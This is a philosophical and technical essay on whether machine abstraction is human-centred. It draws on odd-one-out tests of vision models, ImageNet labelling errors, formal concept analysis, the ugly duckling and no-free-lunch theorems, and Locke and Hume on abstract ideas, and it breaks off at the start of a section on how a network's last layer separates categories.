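# Machine Abstraction and Human Concepts: Where They Differ and When a Difference Is a Bias

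## What it means for a machine to abstract, and what is in dispute

Machine abstraction occurs when a computer system that learns from examples comes to treat different things as the same. A program that labels thousands of photographs "dog" has to disregard breed, pose, lighting and background, and rely on whatever the dogs share. People abstract too, and they design, train and judge such programs with their own groupings in mind. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this makes machine abstraction inherently human-centred, and whether a machine that groups things differently from people has made a mistake.

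Cognitive scientists test how people group things by showing them three pictures and asking which one does not fit with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes giving this odd-one-out test to both people and vision models, which are programs that process images. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the models pick the cat, which the caption calls incorrect. Lampinen and Greff say the models do this because they rely more on superficial properties such as background colour and texture.

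It is not obvious what makes the models' answer incorrect. The test is to pick the picture that does not fit, without specifying in what respect. The fox and the cat are both furry, four-legged mammals, but the photographs of the fox and the starfish also have a real resemblance, apparently in colour and texture. The models' answer may be wrong simply because most people answer otherwise. It may be wrong about the animals, since the fox and the cat are far more closely related to each other than to the starfish, whatever most people think. Or it may be wrong only for some purposes, since it is useless for sorting wildlife pictures but a designer matching pictures by palette might prefer it. The popular answer and the zoological one are the same here, so the example cannot show which of them is the standard for calling the models' answer incorrect.

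ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier's answer can differ from the label without being wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews answers from a strong classifier that were marked wrong under the existing labels. For a photograph labelled "bee", the classifier answered "fly". The insect is a bee-fly, which is a type of fly, so the label is wrong. For another, labelled "dough", it answered "bagel". The photograph shows a bagel before baking, and the right answer depends on where one decides that dough stops and bagel begins, which no further fact about the object would settle. For a third picture, also of dough, the classifier answered "jigsaw puzzle". The pieces look a little like jigsaw pieces, but the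 reviewers rated this a major mistake, one that a person who understands the classes would find obvious.

Such cases are not rare. The five reviewers judged 378 of 676 apparent mistakes to be real; in the other 298, the answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was wrong. When deciding what belonged in a class, they gave more weight to the other ImageNet pictures in it than to the ordinary meaning of its name, and they acknowledge that their severity ratings reflect their own worldview. *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, a project page of the Visual Recognition Group at CTU Prague, lists wrong labels and overlapping class definitions among the dataset's known flaws and announces a complete relabelling of the evaluation images.

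### Abstraction, concepts and representations

To abstract is to treat different things as the same by keeping some of their properties and ignoring the rest. In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) gives the example of the concept "human", which we form by ignoring individual differences in height, hair colour and character. Ignoring more differences gives us "mammal", and then "animal". With the fox, the starfish and the cat, people kept the kind of animal and ignored the backdrop, while the models did something closer to the reverse.

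A feature is a property that a learner detects and uses to tell inputs apart, such as fur or a sandy background. A category is a set of things that a learner or a person treats as the same kind, such as all the pictures a classifier labels "dough".

"Concept" is harder to define, and philosophers have never agreed on a definition. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets that disagreement aside and describes what concepts do. A concept applies to some objects and not to others, and someone who has learned it can perform certain tasks. For example, a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This test is easy to meet, and its results change over time, since "smartphone", for example, was not a human concept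 a hundred years ago.

A definition of machine concepts must not mention people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and adds that it need not have a natural human description. Requiring a human word would make every machine concept a human one by definition, leaving nothing to investigate. A learned concept is therefore a stable distinction that a trained system represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

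Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives (x) by weights (w), adds up the results together with a constant (b), and passes the sum through a fixed function (g):

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a score for each class. Before training, its weights are typically random and its scores are useless. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn": people choose the examples, the arrangement of the units and the measure of error, but the training procedure determines the weights.

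The system turns pixels into scores through intermediate layers, each of which produces its own output. A representation is the pattern of activity in these layers that stands for an input or for some property of it. One can picture it as a point in a space with many dimensions, where inputs that produce similar activity lie close together. The odd one out is then the picture that remains after the two closest points are paired. In the models that chose the cat as the odd one out, the fox lay nearer to the starfish than to the cat.

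Freiesleben sets two conditions for showing that a network uses a concept. Part of the network must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering that part must change the network's predictions in the way that losing the concept would. The first condition is not enough by itself. If basketballs are the only orange things in a set of pictures, for example, activity that accompanies basketballs may reflect their color rather than anything about sport.

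### Origin, content and standard

The statement that machine abstraction is human-centred combines three claims, each of which can be true when the other two are false. The claim about origin is that people supplied the material from which the machine learned. The claim about content is that the resulting concepts match human ones. The claim about standard is that human concepts are the measure of whether the machine's are correct. In the case of the fox, the starfish and the cat, the claim about origin is true, because people built the models and supplied the photographs. The claim about content is false for those pictures, because the models grouped them differently from how people did. Calling the models' grouping "incorrect" assumes a standard, most naturally the answer that people gave.

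In one study of retinal photographs, the machine's abstraction is human only in origin. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks to tell male from female patients. People took the photographs, recorded the patients' sex, and matched the two groups for age, ethnicity and severity of disease. The better network was right on 69 per cent of the test photographs, while earlier evidence cited in the paper indicates that ophthalmologists cannot beat chance. "Male" and "female" are human categories, so the content is foreign only at a lower level, in the visual distinction the network draws. The researchers could find the regions of the retina that influenced the network's answers, but not the specific features within them. They checked those answers against the patients'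 records rather than against human judgements of the pictures, so the standard was not a human judgement either.

Weather forecasting offers a case of human content without a human origin or a human standard. GraphCast, a network from DeepMind, learned from about forty years of reconstructed weather data to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. No labels marked which data contained storms. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few components out of several thousand. One component was active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins, and when they amplified it, GraphCast predicted stronger storms. The component therefore goes some way towards meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions. People built GraphCast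 and chose its variables, so it has a human origin in the weak sense that every network does, but they did not supply the category of cyclone. The standard in training was the weather that followed, which does not depend on what meteorologists call a cyclone.

The match is only partial, as the component scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human-made storm maps. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) then compared GraphCast's activity with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones, and found that each attribute corresponds to several components. Across five independently trained auxiliary networks, the component that best matched a cyclone's position scored between 0.345 and 0.512. GraphCast's information is thus organised partly along the lines of the human category, but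 the model has no single internal counterpart of the word "cyclone".

Research on proteins applies a human standard to material and concepts that are largely not human. ESM-2 is a network trained on the amino-acid sequences of natural proteins, which evolution produced. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) broke the network's activity into components in the same way and scored them by how well they matched 433 categories from Swiss-Prot, a catalogue of protein annotations. Those categories label fewer than 20 per cent of the components. How well a component matches also depends on the unit counted. One component responds to just two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It detects about 1 per cent of the category if one counts amino acids, but every instance in the test set if one counts regions, as Simon and Zou chose to do. They do not treat the unlabelled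 components as errors, and suggest that some may point to annotations the catalogue lacks. Their standard measures how far people can recognise what the network has learned, which is weaker than a standard of truth.

### Where the disagreements lie

People build all these systems, so the dispute over origin is about how far human choices still shape what a network learns. In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2020) treats deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as computation "no longer constrained by human modes of representation". One objection is that people still write constraints into the task. Vasudevan and colleagues describe a picture of a chinchilla that the classifier labelled a hamster. ImageNet has no class for chinchillas, so the classifier could not have given the right answer. However, a fixed list of answers constrains only the network's output, not which features it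 uses to produce that output.

Freiesleben reconstructs the argument that content must be human roughly as follows: networks now perform tasks that only people could perform before, and people rely on concepts to perform them, so the networks must have developed the same concepts. If that is right, efficient prediction would lead to human categories, and people may have acquired their own in that way too, rather than through an innate ability to find the divisions in nature. The argument depends on whether a task has only one solution. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use overall shape, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people do not rely on, or an accident of the data set, such as the background.

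Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, begin from the opposite premise, that people and machines conceptualize the world differently. They describe two overlapping sets of concepts, one human and one machine, and expect that careful inspection would reveal differences even within the overlap. They also present the rival view that the overlap has grown as models have progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code, and will keep growing until no gap remains. They reply that machines that surpass people will do things people do not yet know how to do, so the gap should widen. Both predictions rely heavily on how well machines perform, which is indirect evidence about their concepts. Two sweater classifiers could score equally well even if one used shape and the other used texture.

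Hardly anyone would defend calling a bee-fly a "bee", because biology sets the standard there. For the unbaked bagel, human usage may be the only standard, because "bagel" names something people make for their own purposes. There is also a practical case for a human standard where other answers would be defensible. Freiesleben allows that in applications like autonomous driving, it may be desirable to make networks rely on the same features as people, both for safety and because people can understand those features.

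Researchers also dispute whether a departure from the appropriate standard should be called a "bias". The word has several senses, and a systematic deviation from a norm is enough to count as a bias on only some accounts. Until those senses are separated, it is safer to use the word only in established technical terms such as "inductive bias" and "bias term", neither of which implies a fault. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data; Freiesleben applies the term to the choice of a network's architecture and starting weights. A bias term is the constant b that each unit adds to its sum.

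## Grouping things by shared properties, and why some properties must count for more

According to the classical view, which goes back to Aristotle, a category collects the things that have certain properties in common. Logicians call the set of things in the category its extent and the set of defining properties its intent. Otsuka gives the example of "human", whose extent includes Socrates and Caesar and whose intent includes being rational and walking on two legs. Everything in the extent has all the properties in the intent, and nothing else does. Abstracting then means dropping properties from the intent, which lets more things into the extent.

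If we group things by shared properties, the odd one out among the pictures of the fox, the starfish and the cat should be the one that lacks a property the other two share. But any two of the pictures share some property, so the answer depends on which properties we include.

### Reading categories off a table

Formal concept analysis makes the classical view exact enough to calculate with. The mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced it in the 1980s, according to *Counting Proper Mergings of Chains and Antichains* (2012). It starts from a table with a row for each object and a column for each attribute. In this small invented table, a cross means that the animal has the attribute:

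| | Has fur | Has a backbone | Lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | × | × | |
| Cat | × | × | |
| Trout | | × | × |
| Starfish | | | × |

*LCM from FCA Point of View* (2020) defines two operations on such a table. The first takes a set of objects and returns every attribute that all of them have. The second takes a set of attributes and returns every object that has all of them. A formal concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes, where applying the matching operation to either set returns the other.

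Start with the fox alone. Its attributes are fur and a backbone, and the animals with both are the fox and the cat. The fox by itself is therefore not a category in this table, but the fox and the cat together are. The cat and the trout share only a backbone, and going back from "has a backbone" brings in the fox as well. The fox and the starfish share no attribute in the table, and since every animal meets an empty list of requirements, going back returns all four. Working through every starting set gives six categories:

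- all four animals, with no shared attribute
- fox, cat and trout, which have a backbone
- trout and starfish, which live in water
- fox and cat, which have fur and a backbone
- the trout alone, which has a backbone and lives in water
- an empty category for animals with all three attributes, of which the table has none

If we add a fourth column, "looks orange in its photograph", and mark the fox and the starfish with a cross, the same procedure gives nine categories. The six old groupings remain, and the three new ones are the fox alone, the starfish alone, and the fox with the starfish. The vision models in the odd-one-out test also put the fox and the starfish together. The animals and the procedure are the same, so the new categories come only from the choice to record colour.

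This holds for every table, because the extents are the columns and their overlaps. A new column can add groupings but never remove one. *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024) cites a more general result, that every complete lattice comes from some table, as the fundamental theorem of the field. A complete lattice is a hierarchy in which any set of categories has a nearest common generalization and a nearest common specialization. The method can therefore produce any hierarchy of this kind, and the table determines which one. The same paper analyses a table of nine planets in which Earth, Mars and Pluto are the only small planets with a moon. Those three form a valid formal concept, though few people would have thought to group them.

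Otsuka points out that choosing the columns often takes ingenuity and knowledge of the subject, and that getting such knowledge from human experts was one of the main obstacles in early AI research. The choice also bears on an old complaint that the classical view allows too many categories. The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze objected that one could abstract from cherries and raw meat to a pointless category of red, juicy food. Otsuka replies that formal concept analysis does not allow arbitrary combinations, since finding the attributes a group shares, and then every object that has them, may add other objects to the group. In the first animal table, for example, the fox and the starfish could not form a category without the cat and the trout. But this restriction does not exclude Lotze's category if the table has columns for "red" and "juicy".

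Wittgenstein raised a different objection, which is that many ordinary categories have no defining list of properties. Football, Go and Tetris are all games, but it is hard to name anything that all games share and other activities lack. Three two-coloured discs show how this can happen. One is red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used this example in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) to show that every two things in a group can be alike without the whole group sharing a quality.

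Psychologists also found that people classify an eel as a fish more slowly and less reliably than they do a trout, although both have whatever properties define fish. Many psychologists therefore dropped definitions in favour of similarity. On their accounts, an animal counts as a fish if it is similar enough to a typical fish, or to fish one remembers. These accounts don't require a single property that all fish share, but they do require a way to measure how similar two things are.

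### The ugly duckling theorem

The simplest way to measure similarity is to count the properties two things share. One might count every shared property to avoid favouring some over others. In 1969, the pattern-recognition theorist Satosi Watanabe proved that this measure makes every pair of distinct things equally similar. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

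Take two swans and a duckling, and treat every possible grouping of the three as a property, namely the property of belonging to that group. Each bird is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups:

| Group | First swan | Second swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | | |
| First swan only | × | | |
| Second swan only | | × | |
| Duckling only | | | × |
| Both swans | × | × | |
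| First swan and duckling | × | | × |
| Second swan and duckling | | × | × |
| All three | × | × | × |

The two swans share two of the eight groups, "both swans" and "all three". The duckling also shares two groups with each swan, "all three" and the group containing just that swan and the duckling. Every pair also has the same number of differences, because four groups contain one bird of the pair but not the other, two for each bird. The remaining two groups contain neither.

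The proof extends to any number of objects. With n objects there are 2ⁿ groups, since each object can be in or out. A group that contains two particular objects can include or omit each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such groups. Every pair of objects therefore shares exactly a quarter of all groups. Goodman made the same count independently of Watanabe, and added that in an infinite universe the numbers become infinite and remain equal.

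Ordinary words can describe all eight groups, even the group of the first swan and the duckling, which may seem to be defined by a list rather than a real property. Suppose the swans are white, the duckling is not, and the first swan stands first in line. "White" picks out both swans, "first" picks out the first swan, "white and not first" picks out the second swan, and "not white" picks out the duckling. "First or not white" therefore picks out the first swan and the duckling. Combining "white" and "first" with "and", "or" and "not" gives the remaining groups in the same way.

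Counting only the plain words and ignoring the compounds would then group the swans together, since both are white, but this result depends on which words are plain. Imagine a language with no simple word for "white", but with the word "first" and a word "matched", which applies to a bird when it is both white and first or when it is neither. The first swan and the duckling are matched, but the second swan is not. Speakers who count their plain words will find that the first swan and the duckling share one property and that the second swan shares none with either, so they will consider the second swan the odd one out. They can still express our "white", but only as a compound meaning "both first and matched, or neither". Each language can define the other's words, and logic gives no reason to prefer either.

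Goodman's best-known example works in the same way. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after that date. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem about a kind of relativity that comes from logic and language.

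Hardly anybody accepts that a duckling resembles a swan as much as another swan does, so most people must reject some part of the argument. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson separates the theorem, which is about descriptions, from two further assumptions: that every possible description corresponds to a property, and that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they do not. Many philosophers would reject the first assumption and hold that only some descriptions pick out genuine properties, but Blumson argues that this often fails to help. David Armstrong, for example, accepted properties formed with "and" but not with "or" or "not". Blumson, following John Bacon, argues that on Armstrong's theory each thing has at most one property, in which case any two different things still resemble each other to the same degree,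 zero.

Blumson instead weights each shared property by how natural or important it is, so being white can outweigh being matched. The swans can then be more like each other than like the duckling, but Blumson has to explain where the weights come from.

### Similarity depends on the respect

Goodman had considered weighting properties by importance but doubted its value. Importance, he wrote, is "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may sort the pieces by shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about who owns each piece and where it is going. There is no further fact about which suitcases are really most alike. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red liquid. The colourless pair look more similar, but one contains water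 and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person who learned this would group the red liquid with the water.

Goodman argues that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes redundant. To call the fox and the starfish similar in being orange is only to call them both orange. Motion is also relative, but adding "relative to the platform" completes the claim that a train is moving, whereas adding "in being orange" replaces the claim of similarity with one about colour.

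This seems too harsh as a verdict on similarity in science. Comparisons usually involve many properties at once, and a measure that combines them does more than restate any one of them. One such measure, which Otsuka gives, adds up the differences between two objects a and b over a list of properties, with a weight w for each:

distance = w₁|x₁(a) − x₁(b)| + w₂|x₂(a) − x₂(b)| + … + wₙ|xₙ(a) − xₙ(b)|

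Here x₁(a) is the value of the first property for object a, and so on. In the four-column animal table, a cross can count as 1 and a blank as 0. The fox and the cat differ only in colour, so their distance is the weight of colour. The fox and the starfish differ in fur, backbone and habitat, so their distance is the sum of those three weights. The cat and the starfish differ in all four properties. If all the weights are 1, the fox is at distance 1 from the cat and 3 from the starfish, so the starfish is the odd one out. If colour weighs more than the other three properties together, the cat is the odd one out.

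Equal weights are only as neutral as the list of columns. Fur and a backbone both go with being a mammal, so including both in effect counts the mammals' resemblance twice. If the single colour column were replaced with four columns for hue, brightness, texture and background, and the fox and the starfish agreed on all four while the cat differed, equal weights would make the fox more similar to the starfish than to the cat.

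In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky built this dependence on context into a precise theory. In his theory, similarity increases with the features two things share and decreases with the features only one of them has. Each set of features is weighted by its salience, which can change from one situation to another. The theory also allows for asymmetric judgements, such as when people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, which no ordinary measure of distance can reproduce. Goodman granted that when several laboratory methods agree on how near two colours or pitches are, the result has a good claim to be a standard measure under those conditions, but he thought such experiments create a standard of similarity more than they discover one. Tversky's theory does not refute that point, because it describes the weights people use without giving a reason why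 anyone ought to use them.

### Learning from examples

The same difficulty affects prediction. Goodman describes an investigator who measures two quantities, such as pressure and volume, and finds that all the points so far lie on a straight line. Wherever the next point falls, on the line or off it, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points, so it will be like them in lying on that curve. The principle that the future will be like the past is therefore true whatever happens, so it doesn't help the investigator predict the next point.

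Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, applied this kind of reasoning to learning machines in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. An example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), used there for a related purpose, illustrates his argument. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds and found none tasty. The two untried kinds are, say, the hot, bright bowls with and without a smell.

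Suppose the learner rules out every hypothesis that conflicts with the six bowls and has no preference among the rest. Before the first taste, there were 2⁸ = 256 ways of dividing the eight kinds into tasty and not tasty. After six tastes, four are left, because each of the two untried kinds may still be tasty or not. The smelly, hot, bright bowl is tasty under two of the four and not tasty under the other two, and the same even split holds for the other untried bowl. Trying a seventh kind would settle that kind and leave the eighth as open as before. The learner can therefore report the results for kinds it has tasted, but it can never predict whether an untried kind is tasty.

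To generalize, a learner has to favour some of the hypotheses that fit its examples over others, for a reason other than fit. This preference is an inductive bias, which Mitchell called simply a bias.

This argument uses the same count as the ugly duckling theorem. Labelling the bowls is a way of grouping them, and any two bowls get the same label in exactly half of all labellings, just as any two birds are both in or both out of half of all groups. If every labelling counts equally, a bowl the learner has tasted is no more similar to one untried bowl than to another, so the learner learns nothing about either from tasting it. For this reason, Sterkenburg and Grünwald list Watanabe's theorem as a precursor of the no-free-lunch theorems.

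David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published these results in the 1990s. They concern learners that do have preferences, and ask whether some preferences are better than others. One cautious learner might conclude from the six bad bowls that both untried kinds are bad too. A contrarian might conclude that both are tasty, and a third learner might expect only the smelly one to be tasty. The table gives the number of mistakes that each would make in the four situations still possible:

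| Truth about the untried bowls (no smell, smelly) | Cautious: neither tasty | Contrarian: both tasty | Third: only the smelly one tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the smelly one tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the one without a smell tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each learner gets both bowls right in one situation, one bowl right in two, and neither right in one. On average each gets half the bowls right, the same as tossing a coin. This holds for any number of cases and any way of learning from them, provided we score the learner only on unseen cases and give every possible truth equal weight. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Cross-validation, a standard technique, tests several methods on examples held back from training and keeps the one that does best. By Wolpert's argument, this has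 no more formal justification than keeping the one that does worst.

### Averaging over all possible worlds

The weak point is the average, which counts each of the four possible truths in the oatmeal table equally, however many bad bowls the learner has already tried. That amounts to assuming that the tasted bowls carry no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, building on earlier critics, describe this as an assumption that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all ways of learning come out equally useless. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who points out that giving equal weight to every endless sequence of yes-or-no events may look like having no opinion, but it means being certain in advance that the events will follow no rule a computer could calculate.

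Wolpert anticipated this objection. He agreed that some algorithms do better than others in the real world, but held that anyone who relies on this must show that their own algorithm is one of them. He also argued that equal weighting represents the average case, because among all the ways of weighting possible worlds, as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument only moves the assumption up a level, since it gives equal weight to every weighting. They add that it is unclear what the probability of a whole possible world would be. A degree of belief would need a defence, and a physical chance would need an account of the process that produces worlds. They think Wolpert must justify the equal weighting and has not done so.

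I find no way around that reply, but it defeats only the claim that all learners are equally good.

A weaker result still holds, and it doesn't depend on an average. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. If both bowls are tasty, for example, the cautious learner gets both wrong and the contrarian gets both right.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald go on to argue that many standard algorithms do not work from data alone. They take a second input, a model, which is the set of hypotheses that the user is prepared to consider. A common algorithm picks the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. With the six bad bowls, the result depends heavily on the model:

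- If the user assumes that only smell matters, the examples settle everything. Bowls with and without a smell were bad, so both untried kinds will be bad.
- If the user assumes that all that matters is whether a bowl is both hot and bright, the examples settle nothing about the untried kinds, since no bowl so far was both.
- If the user considers only two hypotheses, that every bowl is tasty and that exactly the hot, bright ones are, the examples rule out the former, and both untried kinds will be tasty.

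Learning theory can show that, for suitable models and with enough examples, this algorithm will do nearly as well on new cases as the best hypothesis in the model. That is a reason to prefer it to an algorithm that picks the hypothesis with the most mistakes. But the guarantee is relative to the model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that one can justify a method relative to a chosen model, but that no model comes with an absolute guarantee that it will work.

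### Whether simplicity can supply the weights

Simplicity is the most popular candidate for a preference that would suit every subject. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) applies it to the ugly duckling theorem. The paper treats each grouping as the output of a computer program and gives less weight to groupings that need longer programs. Two objects are similar if most of the groupings that contain one, counted by weight, also contain the other, so simple shared properties count for much more than contrived ones. If all groupings count equally, exactly half of those that contain one object also contain any given other, so every pair is equally similar, as Watanabe found.

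*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the corresponding argument about learning. The paper measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can produce a million identical labels, but producing a million random labels takes a program about as long as the list itself. Almost all possible data sets are like the random labels. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, however long they are. An average that weights all possible data sets equally is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to learn.

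Real data sets are more regular than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and data tables, and most of the labels shrank to well below the size that random ones would need. They also found that networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. Networks designed for photographs still learned from tables about matters such as airline delays when the tables were rearranged as images. Language models, even untrained ones with random weights, preferred simple number sequences.

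These experiments explain well why one kind of network can learn so many subjects, but they do not make simplicity a neutral standard. One reason is that the evidence comes from what the paper calls "the real-world learning problems we care about". People collect data where they expect to find a pattern, and inferring that the next problem will be like the previous ones is itself a generalization from examples.

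The other reason is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with words for "white" and "first", the group of the two swans has a short description and the group of the first swan and the duckling has a long one. In a language with words for "first" and "matched", the lengths are reversed. Defenders of simplicity can answer that any general-purpose programming language can simulate any other, so the shortest programs in two such languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters for a large body of data, but it can decide the result for three birds or three photographs. Simplicity may not even favour the human answer about the fox, the starfish and the cat, because "mostly orange" is far easier to express than "mammal" in a program that starts from pixels.

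### Human learners

Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to formal rules for getting from data to conclusions, and that everyday human reasoning may not follow any such rule. Mitchell's argument applies with or without a formal rule, to anyone who draws a conclusion about a new case that the examples leave open. People do this from a very early age. Parab's survey of computer models of concept learning, *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), cites experiments in which three-year-olds learned the meaning of a new word from a single example. A single dog belongs to an enormous number of possible groupings, half of which leave out any other given dog. A child who then calls the right animals dogs must favour some of those groupings over others.

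Many of the models in Parab's survey reproduce this ability by making shorter rules more probable. Someone still has to choose the basic concepts used to build the rules, and Parab treats the question of which concepts the human mind starts with and which it learns as open. A theory of people therefore faces the same problem as the one raised by "white" and "matched".

The vision models that grouped the fox with the starfish are therefore not at fault merely for weighting some properties more than others, since people have to do so too. Concluding that their weights are as good as any others would also be a mistake, because it requires weighting all possibilities equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald found no justification for doing that. Every learner needs preferences, which the functional account of bias calls biases, but the theorems do not determine which preferences are right. An argument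 for weighting kinship above colour has to rest on something else, such as the purpose of the grouping or the existence of natural kinds, which are divisions that exist in the world before anyone draws them.

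## How a neural network forms features and categories

A person chose the features that form the columns of the animal tables. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 1991 that AI researchers made such choices themselves and left their programs little to do except search. Cameron Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) starts from an old dispute about triangles and argues that one type of neural network avoids this problem because it forms its own features from pixels.

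### Locke's triangle

Every triangle anyone has seen was equilateral, isosceles or scalene, with angles of particular sizes, but the general idea of a triangle has to cover them all. John Locke wrote in 1690 that it must therefore be "all and none of these at once", which is a contradiction if the idea is a mental picture. Leaving out every property in which triangles differ doesn't help much, because nobody can draw or imagine a figure with no particular angles or lengths.

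Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), asked readers to look in their own minds for Locke's abstract idea of a triangle. He doubted that children must have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies" before they can chat about sugar-plums. He argued that there are no abstract ideas and that a particular triangle stands for all the others. A geometer may picture a right-angled isosceles triangle while proving that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The geometer never mentions the right angle or the equal sides in the proof, so it also holds for triangles without them. Berkeley granted that one can consider a figure "merely as triangular", which concedes much of what Locke wanted. This still leaves unexplained how a mind picks out the triangularity and disregards the rest.

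Hume sided with Berkeley in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that the word "triangle" brings one particular triangle to mind, along with a habit of recalling others when we need them. If someone pictures an equilateral triangle and claims that the three angles of a triangle are always equal, scalene and isosceles triangles "crowd in upon us" and show that the claim is false. Hume could not explain how the right example comes to mind when needed, and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

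Buckner thinks the same mechanism solves both the problem of getting from conflicting examples to a category and the problem of getting from a category back to suitable examples.

### Transformational abstraction

Engineers use the term nuisance variation for differences between pictures that don't matter for recognizing an object, such as its position, size and angle. A front view of a cat may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a front view of a dog than to a rear view of a cat. Buckner borrows a comparison from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues, in which each category is a sheet of paper and the sheets start out crumpled together in a ball. The network's layers gradually unfold the sheets until they are separate.

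Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. Each layer converts the examples into a form that tolerates more nuisance variation than the last. For a given range of classification tasks, one form is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that a system must overcome to perform them. The definition has to mention tasks because they determine which variation is a nuisance. The direction a cat is facing, for example, is a nuisance for someone naming the animal, but not for someone predicting where it will run.

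The category "triangle" is a region of the network's space of activity, and equilateral and scalene triangles occupy different points in it. This removes the contradiction from Locke's triangle, because no single point has to be equilateral and scalene at once. Nobody has to be able to picture the region, either.

### Filter, threshold and pooling

Buckner's claim concerns convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole of an image. For example, in a row of seven pixels where 0 is dark and 9 is bright, a filter can subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It gives 9 where dark turns to bright and −9 where bright turns to dark. In the formula for a unit, this filter's weights are −1 and 1, and the constant b is 0. The function g is a threshold that replaces negative numbers with 0. Pooling then keeps the largest of the first three results and the largest of the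 last three.

| | Pixels | After filter | After threshold | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright bar | 0 9 9 9 9 0 0 | 9 0 0 0 −9 0 | 9 0 0 0 0 0 | 9 0 |
| Same bar, one pixel to the right | 0 0 9 9 9 9 0 | 0 9 0 0 0 −9 | 0 9 0 0 0 0 | 9 0 |
| Wider bar that touches the left side | 9 9 9 9 9 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 −9 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| First bar, three pixels to the right | 0 0 0 0 9 9 9 | 0 0 0 9 0 0 | 0 0 0 9 0 0 | 0 9 |

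The first two rows produce the same output although the edge has moved. If we add up the differences between pixels with equal weights, the first bar is at distance 18 from its shifted copy and 9 from the wider bar. After pooling, those distances are 0 and 9, so the three steps have changed which bar counts as more similar to the first.

The tolerance is limited, since in the last row the edge has moved into the other half and the output changes from 9 0 to 0 9. Pooling again, over both numbers, would give 9 in either case. Convolutional networks repeat the steps many times, so tolerance grows from layer to layer, and later filters combine edges into angles and angles into figures. The design goes back to the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima built in 1979 after discoveries about cells in the visual cortex of cats. Modern versions use many filters at once, each a small grid of learned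 weights.

### How the last layer separates categories

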